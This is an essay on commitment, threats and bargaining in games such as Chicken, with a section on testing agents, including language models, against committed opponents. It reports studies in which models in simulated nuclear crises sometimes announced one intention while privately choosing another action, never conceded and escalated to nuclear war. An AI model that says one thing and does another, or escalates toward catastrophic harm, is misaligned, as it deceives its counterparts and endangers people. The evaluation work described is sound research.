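A driver swerves to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car. The boulder isn't exploiting the driver, and a reputation for stubbornness wouldn't have stopped it. Macé and colleagues treat committed opponents in much the same way, so on their view the agent should swerve when p is close to 1. This position depends on two premises: that the opponents counted in p would dare even against an agent known to refuse, and that swerving for them doesn't create more of them.

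Samin doubts the second premise and would treat such "stones" like any other threatener. In the comments on his *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a commenter objected that any sensible driver swerves for a boulder, or for a charging animal too simple to predict anyone. But if agents make that exception, opponents gain by pretending to be boulders.

Samin replies that an agent should swerve for a boulder that simple physics sent down the hill, but not for one that somebody set rolling because agents swerve, even if that person never tried to predict this agent in particular. He applies the same test to rent and concludes that a tenant who pays isn't giving in to a threat, because the landlord would evict a non-payer anyway to let the flat to someone else.

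Another participant argued that an opponent is still an agent if it becomes a rock for one encounter and enjoys the winnings afterwards, or if it sends a rock in its place. Companies do something similar when they make angry customers deal with staff who have no authority to negotiate.

Samin's test picks out the blind committers and suits someone choosing a policy for all agents of a kind. It is less useful to a single driver, because a boulder launched last year does as much damage as a natural one. Suppose that out of 100 opponents, 5 are natural boulders, 94 are boulders that people launched because agents usually swerve, and 1 is responsive. A lone agent that could tell them apart and never swerved for launched boulders would lose 945 points. If it refused to swerve for only just over one launched boulder in ten, as Samin's rule allows, it would lose about 184. If it always yielded,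 it would lose 100.

It can also be hard to tell where a commitment came from. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit called "I shall do X unless you do Y" a threat if doing X would be worse for both sides, and a warning if it would be worse only for the listener. If bandits demand half a farmer's wheat, and would otherwise happily kill the farmer and take all of it, they are giving a warning. An agent that ignores only threats should hand over the wheat. But as one reader of Yudkowsky's fiction points out, bandits who are bluffing then have good reason to act like killers. The farmer therefore has to estimate the probability that the bandits mean it, which is again p.

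### Threats that depend on someone giving in

Yudkowsky holds that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. If committing earned nothing, nobody would do it. Under his rule for the ultimatum game, an agent still accepts most unfair demands, but he later went further, arguing that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since it could always behave like one (quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, 2025).

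Yudkowsky's example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. He adds a third move, Nuke, which gives both players −100. A player who plans to defect can threaten to play Nuke unless the opponent cooperates. The threat may work on a pliable opponent, but it would achieve nothing against a rock that always defects. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent should be able to respond to mutually beneficial offers but gains nothing from being able to respond to threats.

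Parfit had told a similar story, in which two people share a desert island and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One of them always carries out threats and has a bomb that could destroy the island, so the other has to work as a slave. The slave gets free by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. Then the bomb's owner momentarily forgets that the former slave has changed and threatens to set it off unless he is given a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it, whereas an updateless agent that had judged the risk worth taking would accept both acquiring it and acting on it.

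He also noted that the bomb's owner had been foolish not to threaten to ignore any such change in the slave. The person who posted Yudkowsky's statement proposes the same countermove, in which a threatener nukes rocks as well, to keep its other victims convinced that turning into a rock won't help them. Yudkowsky's statement allows for such an exception for opponents who want to punish particular ways of deciding and will accept losses to do it.

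We can work out when such punishment would pay in Chicken. Let g₀ be the share of agents who refuse if opponents give way to refusers, and g₁ the share who still refuse if opponents crash into them. A threatener who gives way to refusers and dares against everyone else averages −g₀. One who always dares averages −10g₁. Always daring is better only if

g₁ < g₀/10,

so it has to eliminate more than 90% of the refusing.

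The agent faces the same sum from the other side. Let d₀ be the share of opponents who dare against a yielder, and d₁ the share who would dare against a known refuser. Yielding averages −d₀, because the agent wins whenever the opponent swerves, and refusing averages −10d₁. Refusing is better only if

d₁ < d₀/10.

If 99% of opponents dare against an agent that yields, refusing every dare leaves the agent better off only if it lowers that share below 9.9%, so about 90% of the opponents who dare would have to stop. If the agent refuses just over one dare in ten, about 47% of them would have to stop.

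Outright refusal is therefore justified only if nearly all daring depends on agents giving in. That may well be true where 99% of opponents dare, but it can't be true where 99% are committed, because p counts only those who would dare even if agents never gave in. Yudkowsky's exception is also too narrow, since an opponent who commits blindly will crash into a rock without wishing to punish anyone.

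Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have a complete theory. He meant only to describe some properties that a solution should have. When another participant in the discussion doubted that his reasoning about the ultimatum game generalised, he agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve.

### Whether the opponent will respond at all

The argument for refusing assumes that the opponent looks at the agent's policy and plays the best reply to it. DiGiovanni considers confidence in this assumption the most important mistake discussed in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. An opponent may ignore the agent's policy for the same reason that a refuser ignores the opponent's.

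He argues that committing to a fair demand and refusing unfair ones would solve the problem only if opponents reliably chose their best reply, or if nearly all capable agents reasoned about bargaining in the same way and adopted the same fair policy. In the second case, each agent would also have to treat its own choice as settling what the others do.

In Chicken, an opponent can make itself unresponsive quite easily. A commenter under Kokotajlo's essay suggested wearing a blindfold in response to a driver who throws away the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment, because the driver then acts on prior beliefs and hopes that others will adjust. A blindfolded driver should dare if they think that fewer than one agent in ten refuses, regardless of whether their opponent has thrown away its steering wheel.

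A commenter gave the best answer to DiGiovanni, arguing that two agents don't need to share a way of reasoning. An opponent may be able to read the agent's code and see that it won't accept an excessive demand, or it may have learned from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair demands. Either would give it a reason to demand less.

DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities matter but replied that the first applies equally to the opponent. An opponent that has committed to a high demand can hope that the agent will read the opponent's code and give way. He added that an agent takes a risk by insisting on fairness with everyone if it thinks some opponents may be committed to high demands.

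The calculations for Chicken support his point, because the threshold is the same on both sides. An agent that can't tell which opponents dare unconditionally does better by yielding than by refusing outright if more than a tenth of them do, and an opponent that can't tell which agents refuse unconditionally should likewise swerve if more than a tenth of them do. Both conditions can hold in the same population, and the payoffs don't determine which side should adapt.

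There are still reasons to expect one side to be more common. DiGiovanni thinks that hawkish demands are generally riskier than fair ones, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand, and that evolution tends to favour a preference for fairness. Kokotajlo adds that bullying is tempting only to someone who expects targets to give in. A bully who expects many targets to resist would also expect a series of destructive fights, and perhaps other agents joining forces against it.

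These are good reasons to expect p to be low before the agent has other evidence, but they don't help an agent that has still found p to be 0.99. DiGiovanni also points out that selection favours agents whose visible dispositions lead others to treat them well. If the opponent didn't look at the agent's disposition, the agent gains nothing by acting on it, even if seeing it would have deterred the opponent.

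### Distrusting a high estimate

Someone who accepts all this might still deny that the agent should believe p is 0.99. Every responsive opponent wants the agent to believe this, and some can cause that belief by influencing what the agent thinks about. One participant in the discussion of Samin's rule warned against letting anyone with opposed interests manipulate the information you rely on, especially if they are more capable than you.

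Suppose the agent's evidence points to p = 0.99, but it thinks opponents may have planted that evidence, in which case p is really 0.02. The payoffs of all three policies change in proportion to p or not at all, so the agent can use the average of the two values.

| Chance that the evidence was planted | Always refuse | Refuse just over 10% of dares | Always yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −9.90 | −1.88 | −1 |
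| 25% | −7.48 | −1.42 | −1 |
| 50% | −5.05 | −0.96 | −1 |
| 75% | −2.63 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 95% | −0.69 | −0.13 | −1 |

Refusing every dare beats yielding only if the agent is at least 92% sure that someone has deceived it. Refusing just over one dare in ten beats yielding once the agent is about 48% sure. Distrust is therefore a stronger argument for refusing sometimes than for refusing every time.

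How suspicious the agent should be depends on how many points an opponent would lose by faking the evidence. A responsive opponent loses nothing by daring against a known yielder, so a long record of such dares is very weak evidence about p. Crashing into a known refuser leaves the opponent 9 points worse off than swerving. If the figure of 0.99 comes from encounters like that, faking it would have required real crashes. A threatener with a large enough audience might do this. Ten staged crashes would leave it 90 points worse off, and it would recover them once 90 later agents had yielded instead of refusing.

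An agent could also decide never to believe that p is high, whatever the evidence. In practice, it would refuse outright at every value of p. This policy works only if almost all such evidence is false. If 99% of the agent's opponents really were committed, it would average −9.9 and could dismiss each new crash as another attempt to fool it.

### Refusing for the benefit of other agents

A refusal can be worth more to other agents than to the one that refuses. Suppose 1,000 agents face the same pool of opponents, and each crash discourages 20 later dares, spread evenly among the agents. Each discouraged dare saves a yielding agent 1 point. The refuser ends up 9 points worse off than if it had yielded, but the group saves 20 points, for a net gain of 11. The refuser's own share of the 20 points is only 0.02. A single crash would have to discourage more than 9,000 dares for the refuser to benefit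 personally.

Economists call a benefit like this a public good because people enjoy it whether or not they helped to provide it. The earlier mix of 5 committed opponents, 94 blind committers and 1 responsive opponent in every 100 shows how strongly an agent can be tempted to leave refusing to others. The table gives one agent's average payoff, assuming that the blind committers stop locking in once they learn that agents refuse often enough.

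| This agent's policy | The other agents refuse often enough | The other agents yield |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | −0.50 | −9.90 |
| Refuse just over 10% of dares | −0.10 | −1.88 |
| Always yield | −0.06 | −1.00 |

Each agent does best by yielding, whatever the others do. But each gets −1 if they all yield and −0.50 if they all refuse. They do even better if they all refuse just over one dare in ten. That policy is also easier to sustain, since an agent that abandons it gains only about 0.035 per encounter, compared with 0.44 for abandoning a policy of always refusing.

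Not all 1,000 agents have to refuse. If 101 of them always refuse and the others always yield, a blind committer averages −1.01 by locking in and −1 by swerving, so it stops locking in. The 101 refusers then average −0.50, which is better than the −1 they would get if their coalition broke up. While the coalition is only just large enough, each member has a reason to stay, because blind committers could start locking in again if one left.

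The members still have to go through the crashes from which the blind committers learn to stop. A refuser scores 8.9 points less than a yielder in each of those crashes and gains half a point in each later encounter, so it needs about 18 later encounters to make up for each crash.

This makes the premise behind principled refusal less demanding than DiGiovanni's version of it. An agent can deter blind committers without nearly everyone reasoning as it does, provided that its decision determines what slightly more than a tenth of agents do and that opponents notice. Neither condition is guaranteed, and an agent that can't count on both faces the right-hand column of the table, where refusing lowers its payoff without deterring anyone.

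Groups can also change the payoffs. In the first example, the agents could give a refuser 9 points for each crash and keep the remaining 11. Or they could punish opponents for daring instead of relying on victims to refuse. Kokotajlo observes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but governments suppress kidnapping, so it still isn't a major problem in most countries.

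If 99 in 100 opponents are committed in the strict sense, however, refusing protects nobody, because there are hardly any dares to discourage.

### When a crash is far worse for the agent

So far, a crash has been ten times as bad as yielding for both sides. According to one of Yudkowsky's readers, the ideal society in his fiction would destroy the universe rather than give in to aliens who threatened to destroy it unless they got $5. In a less extreme case, a crash gives the agent −10,000 and the opponent still gets −10.

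The threshold for outright refusal falls from 1/10 to 1/10,000. Refusing a tenth of dares still deters responsive opponents, because they have as much to lose as before, but it now gives the agent

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10,000) = −1,000.9

against each committed opponent. This is better than always yielding only if p is below about 1/1,000. At p = 0.99, refusing outright averages −9,900, refusing a tenth of dares averages about −991, and yielding still gives −1.

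For an agent that randomises, the difference between its loss and the opponent's matters more than the size of its own loss. If the opponent also gets −10,000 from a crash, the agent only has to refuse slightly more than one dare in 10,000 to deter the opponent.

| Agent's crash payoff | Opponent's crash payoff | Always refusing beats yielding if p is below | Refusals needed to deter responsive opponents | This beats yielding if p is below |
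|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | 1/10 | 10% | 0.53 |
| −10,000 | −10 | 1/10,000 | 10% | 0.001 |
| −10,000 | −10,000 | 1/10,000 | 0.01% | 0.50 |

In theory, then, two sides that both face ruin can deter each other with a tiny chance of refusing, but in practice an opponent could hardly tell an agent that refuses once in 10,000 dares from one that never refuses.

An agent that stands to lose far more than its opponent has a weaker case for refusing, even if it believes that committed opponents are rare. Judging only from past encounters, it would need to see about 30,000 opponents all swerve against known refusers to be 95% confident that p was below 1/10,000. Misreadings also matter more, since even with no committed opponents, outright refusal is worthwhile only if responsive opponents read the agent correctly more than 99.99% of the time.

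### Refusing on principle

Kokotajlo mentions one more reason to refuse, which doesn't rely on deterrence. An agent may value justice or fairness for its own sake and so count giving in to a bully as an extra loss. If this loss is v points on top of the usual 1, yielding to a dare gives the agent −(1 + v), and it prefers to refuse when p is below (1 + v)/10.

At p = 0.99, refusing is the better choice only if v is more than 8.9. An agent that would refuse at every value of p, including 1, must have a v of at least 9, which makes giving in at least as bad as a crash. If a crash gives −10,000, v must be at least 9,999. An agent with values like these makes no mistake by refusing, but anyone who meets it faces a committed opponent.

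## Testing an agent against committed opponents

An agent's account of its policy is weak evidence of how it will play, because it may plan to refuse a dare and then yield when one comes. A tester can instead run the agent against opponents whose behaviour the tester controls and count the outcomes.

### Setting up the test

Some opponents should be scripted to dare in every encounter, and the others should adapt by playing the best reply to the agent's policy. With the payoffs used here, an adaptive opponent dares only if the agent yields to more than 90% of dares.

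If the agent is a program, an adaptive opponent can come close to perfect prediction. The tester puts the same dare to 1,000 fresh copies of the agent, counts how many yield, and has the opponent play accordingly. The observed rate will usually be within 2 percentage points of the true rate. Nobody can copy a person, so an opponent for human subjects has to learn from earlier rounds and must sometimes dare just to see how the subject responds. Those trial dares hurt even an agent that would deter a perfect predictor, so the tester should count them separately.

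Before each encounter, the tester tells the agent what share of its opponents always dare, and that the rest predict its policy and play the best reply to it. The real mix should match the stated one. Repeating the test with shares from 0 to 100% shows whether the agent's behaviour depends on the prior.

The tester records how often the agent yields to a dare, how many encounters end in a crash, and how much the agent loses to adaptive opponents. This loss is how far its average payoff against them falls below 0, the payoff a known refuser would get.

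Measuring an agent's yielding rate can take many encounters. An agent that yields 90% of the time will yield to 30 dares in a row about 4% of the time, so the tester needs roughly 30 dares to distinguish it from one that always yields. A refuser faces few dares, because adaptive opponents swerve. If the stated share of committed opponents is 5%, it would need about 600 encounters to face 30 dares.

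The tester should also ask the agent for its plan in advance and compare this with what it does when an opponent dares. If the agent plans to refuse but then yields, an opponent that can predict this will dare. The tester can also ask how likely the agent thinks it is that its opponent would dare against a known refuser. If the agent answers 50% after being told that 5% of opponents are committed, it doesn't believe the tester, and its yielding rate reflects its own estimate.

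### Reading the results

The table shows some patterns a tester might find. The last two columns give the results of 100 encounters at a stated share of 30%.

| Dares the agent yields to at stated shares of 5%, 30% and 80% | Likely policy | Crashes | Points lost to adaptive opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100% | Yields whatever the prior | 0 | 70 |
| 0%, 0%, 0% | Refuses whatever the prior | 30 | 0 |
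| 0%, 100%, 100% | Picks the better of refusing and yielding | 0 | 70 |
| 89%, 89%, 100% | Randomises when that has the higher expected payoff | about 3 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 95% | Yields too often to deter anyone, but still crashes | 5 | about 102 |

At a stated share of 30%, the agents in the first and third rows both yield, so a test at that share alone can't distinguish an agent that always yields from one that has calculated that yielding is better. At 5%, the agent that always yields still does so, while the other refuses.

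It is especially informative to tell the agent that 0% or 100% of opponents are committed. At 0%, opponents dare only because the agent's policy makes daring their best response. An agent that believes the figure and still yields every time is ignoring the prior, perhaps because it decides what to do only after seeing the dare. At 100%, the agent can't influence any opponent, so it should yield if it cares only about these payoffs. If it refuses, it either values refusal for its own sake or doesn't believe the figure.

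An agent might also yield less often as the stated share of committed opponents rises. Since these opponents don't respond to refusal, this pattern would suggest that the agent wants to punish them or has misunderstood the game.

Changing the crash payoff provides another check. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a comparison of models across many games, includes both ordinary Chicken and a version with a worse crash payoff. If an agent refuses outright when the stated share of committed opponents is 5%, it should stop refusing when the crash payoff changes from −10 to −100, because the threshold falls to 1/100, below that share.

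### How people respond to commitment

Experiments on people have used parts of this design. In Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), *Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types*, subjects bargained in a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's model. The experimenters added computer players that never changed their demands, so they knew which players were committed and could tell when a person was only imitating one. Researchers studying real kidnappers or governments rarely know who is committed. Subjects imitated the computer players, which matched the theory qualitatively but not exactly. The experiment can't show how people behave when a crash is possible, because holding out in this kind of bargaining only delays agreement.

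In *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, Malik, Mihm and colleagues also introduced players who never backed down. Men imitated these players more than women did, but only when players didn't know each other's gender. What subjects know about their opponents can therefore change how they bargain, so a tester should vary the share of committed opponents without changing how opponents are described.

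*Never Retreat, Never Surrender* (Palacio García and Cortés Aguilar, 2010) reports an experiment at the University of Granada in which 144 students played Chicken for money. Player A chose a rule for responding to each of player B's possible moves, and B chose a single move. If only one player yielded, that player earned €4 and the other earned €8. Each earned €5 if both swerved and €2 if they crashed. Subjects played once, then ten more rounds with a new partner each time.

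In one version, A could show B the chosen rule, which was binding. In another, A could send a message about the rule but was free to lie. In a third, A couldn't communicate. The table shows how the last round ended.

| Outcome in the last round | Binding message (29 pairs) | Non-binding message (28 pairs) | No message (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 62% | 14% | 20% |
| B wins | 7% | 68% | 20% |
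| Both swerve | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| Crash | 7% | 14% | 60% |

Subjects had to learn to use commitment. In the first game, A won 46% to 48% of the time in all three versions. By the last round, A won most of the time with binding messages, and only 2 of the 29 pairs crashed. *The bargaining power of commitment* (García, Aguilar and Muñoz Herrera, 2015) is a later version of the study.

The non-binding messages come closer to the problem of recognising a committed opponent. Over the ten rounds, about a third of the messages were threats to dare whatever B did. Only about 35% of the players who sent these threats had chosen a rule that would answer a dare with a dare. At that rate, daring would have earned B about €5.90 on average and swerving about €4.10, so B was right to dare. B swerved only 27% of the time after a message of any kind.

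This doesn't show that people would ignore such threats in a more dangerous game. On a scale where winning is worth 0 and yielding −1, a crash in this experiment is worth −1.5, so B should swerve only if more than two-thirds of threats are real. If a crash were worth −10, B should swerve if more than a tenth were real, and 35% would be well above that threshold. Fewer players might also bluff if a crash were that bad.

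When Player A couldn't communicate, 9 of the 15 pairs crashed in the last round. A averaged €3.60, but would have averaged €4.80 by yielding to the 80% of opponents who dared. Refusing to yield could not deter these opponents, because they could not see A's rule.

The study leaves out much of the test. Binding messages removed any doubt about whether A was committed, and the experimenters didn't control how many of the non-binding threats were real. They also didn't tell player B what share of threats were real, so B couldn't adjust to it.

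Other experiments disagree on how keen people are to commit. In *Bidding to Commit*, subjects played games including hawk–dove, and one member of each pair couldn't change their move after making it. These players got their preferred outcome more often, and most subjects bid for that role, though slightly less than it was worth. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let responders in an ultimatum game commit in advance to rejecting some offers. Responders took advantage of this, but less than theory predicts.

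By contrast, Cason, Saijo and colleagues found in *Non-excludable Public Goods Experiments* that subjects committed less often over the course of the experiment. Subjects could commit to contributing nothing to a good that both players would share, which made the game like hawk–dove. The researchers attribute the decline to spite, not kindness. If people will accept a loss to spite a committed player, commitment is worth less than the payoffs suggest. A tester who ignores this may mistake spite for a policy of deterrence.

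### Language models in Chicken

Researchers have tested language models in Chicken many times, but usually to see whether they cooperate. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) presented 15 models with 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on different games. Both sides cooperated in 77% of the Chicken cases, compared with 47% in the prisoner's dilemma. Models that defected in the prisoner's dilemma also showed some tendency to defect in Chicken.

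If the models swerved independently and equally often, a 77% rate of mutual swerving would mean that each swerved about 88% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often they would yield to an opponent that had already dared. Two agents that always swerve would cooperate every time, yet either would lose to every adaptive opponent. The most exploitable policy can therefore get the highest score on a benchmark that rewards cooperation.

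In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers gave models a score for how similar they were to the other player. Without a score, most models swerved about 90% of the time in Chicken, which matched the mixed-strategy equilibrium for the study's payoffs. With one, they tended to swerve more often, usually every time, whatever the score.

The 90% figure is close to the rate that just deters adaptive opponents here, but this is a coincidence, because these models chose without seeing the opponent's move, while the deterrent policy concerns what an agent does after a dare. The effect of the scores does show that a sentence about the opponent can change how often a model swerves. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Long and Teplica, in which models contributed different amounts to a shared fund when told that they were playing against a copy of themselves. A statement about the share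 of committed opponents might have a similar effect even if the model didn't calculate anything from it, so a tester should check whether the model's choices change near the thresholds or shift in a way unrelated to them.

A brief search in October 2026 found no study of AI systems that varies the share of committed opponents, though one may exist. It is therefore unclear whether language models yield more readily when committed opponents are more common.

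### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides more evidence on how models treat threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

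No model ever used any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. When the models de-escalated, they only became less aggressive. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

The other side de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and alerts as well as strikes. The few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would follow through. If an opponent in Chicken yielded to only 25% of dares, daring would have an average payoff of −7.5 and swerving would be much better, yet these models kept threatening each other. They may have regarded a clash as less bad than a crash in Chicken, or responded poorly to an opponent's refusal to back down.

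GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline. It announced moderate actions, carried them out, and lost all four of its games against the other models. Payne argues that its opponents escalated because they trusted it to hold back. This resembles daring in Chicken against a player known to yield, although GPT-5.2 never formally conceded. When it played a copy of itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. A tester who saw only that game would learn little about how GPT-5.2 fares against an aggressive opponent.

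GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level was 900 in those games, on a scale that ended at 1,000, compared with 175 in games without a deadline. Twice, its opponent, Gemini, noted that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it threatened, and was then destroyed. An opponent that had learned GPT-5.2's policy from games without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it played with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so they can't isolate the effect of the deadline. Even so, a tester should run the test both with and without a deadline.

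The simulation also replaced some of the models' choices with more aggressive ones, to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident replaced a less extreme choice, though some of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as its choice. A tester should record an agent's choices separately from the actions that resulted, or accidents will make the agent look more committed than it is.

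The models' refusal to concede doesn't show that they would refuse to yield to a committed opponent in Chicken. All their opponents were other models, none scripted to dare every time. Both sides moved at once and couldn't read each other's policies. The models also weren't told how bad losing was compared with war. In some scenarios they were warned that backing down could cause allies to defect, and each model played a leader with an assigned temperament. If a model considered defeat as bad as nuclear war, never conceding would be its best policy even if every opponent were committed.

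These differences may also explain why the models in *GT-HarmBench* and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* looked so accommodating. A model might swerve in a single round of Chicken and still refuse to concede when playing a threatened head of state. A tester should therefore use the same payoffs and opponents in both an abstract game and a realistic story. In both versions the crash is simulated, so the model loses nothing.

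Developers have since released successors to all three of Payne's models, so these results are already out of date, and earlier work is even more so. Payne describes two studies from 2024. In one, several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, and in the other, models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne sees parallels between the new results and an earlier tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which OpenAI's models cooperated even when this hurt them badly. Some tendencies may therefore persist across generations, but testers would need to check this for each new model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is a more recent test of how models handle escalation and arms control.

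### Agents that learn to make commitments

Other researchers train agents to negotiate instead of testing existing models. In Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, each agent first proposes an action for itself. The agents then see all the proposals and decide whether to commit to the joint plan. If they all commit, the game forces them to carry it out. Otherwise, they all choose freely.

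The agents learn by trial and error what to propose, when to commit and what to do if there is no deal. While learning, each agent considers how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit, using either the others' actual policies or its own estimates of them. Zhu and colleagues report that their agents learned faster and earned more than agents trained with several other methods, including contracts with payments and mediation by a third party.

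In Chicken, such agents could agree to swerve together, which would give each −0.5. If they would otherwise play the random equilibrium, where each expects about −0.53, both would gain slightly by committing to swerve. But an agent that expected to win without a deal would decline, because winning would give it 0.

The training could help a tester build adaptive opponents, since the agents learn to anticipate each other's responses. But it doesn't show how an agent should respond to a committed opponent. Commitments in this system bind only when everyone agrees, so no agent can use it to commit to daring on its own, and an opponent already committed to daring would decline the deal.
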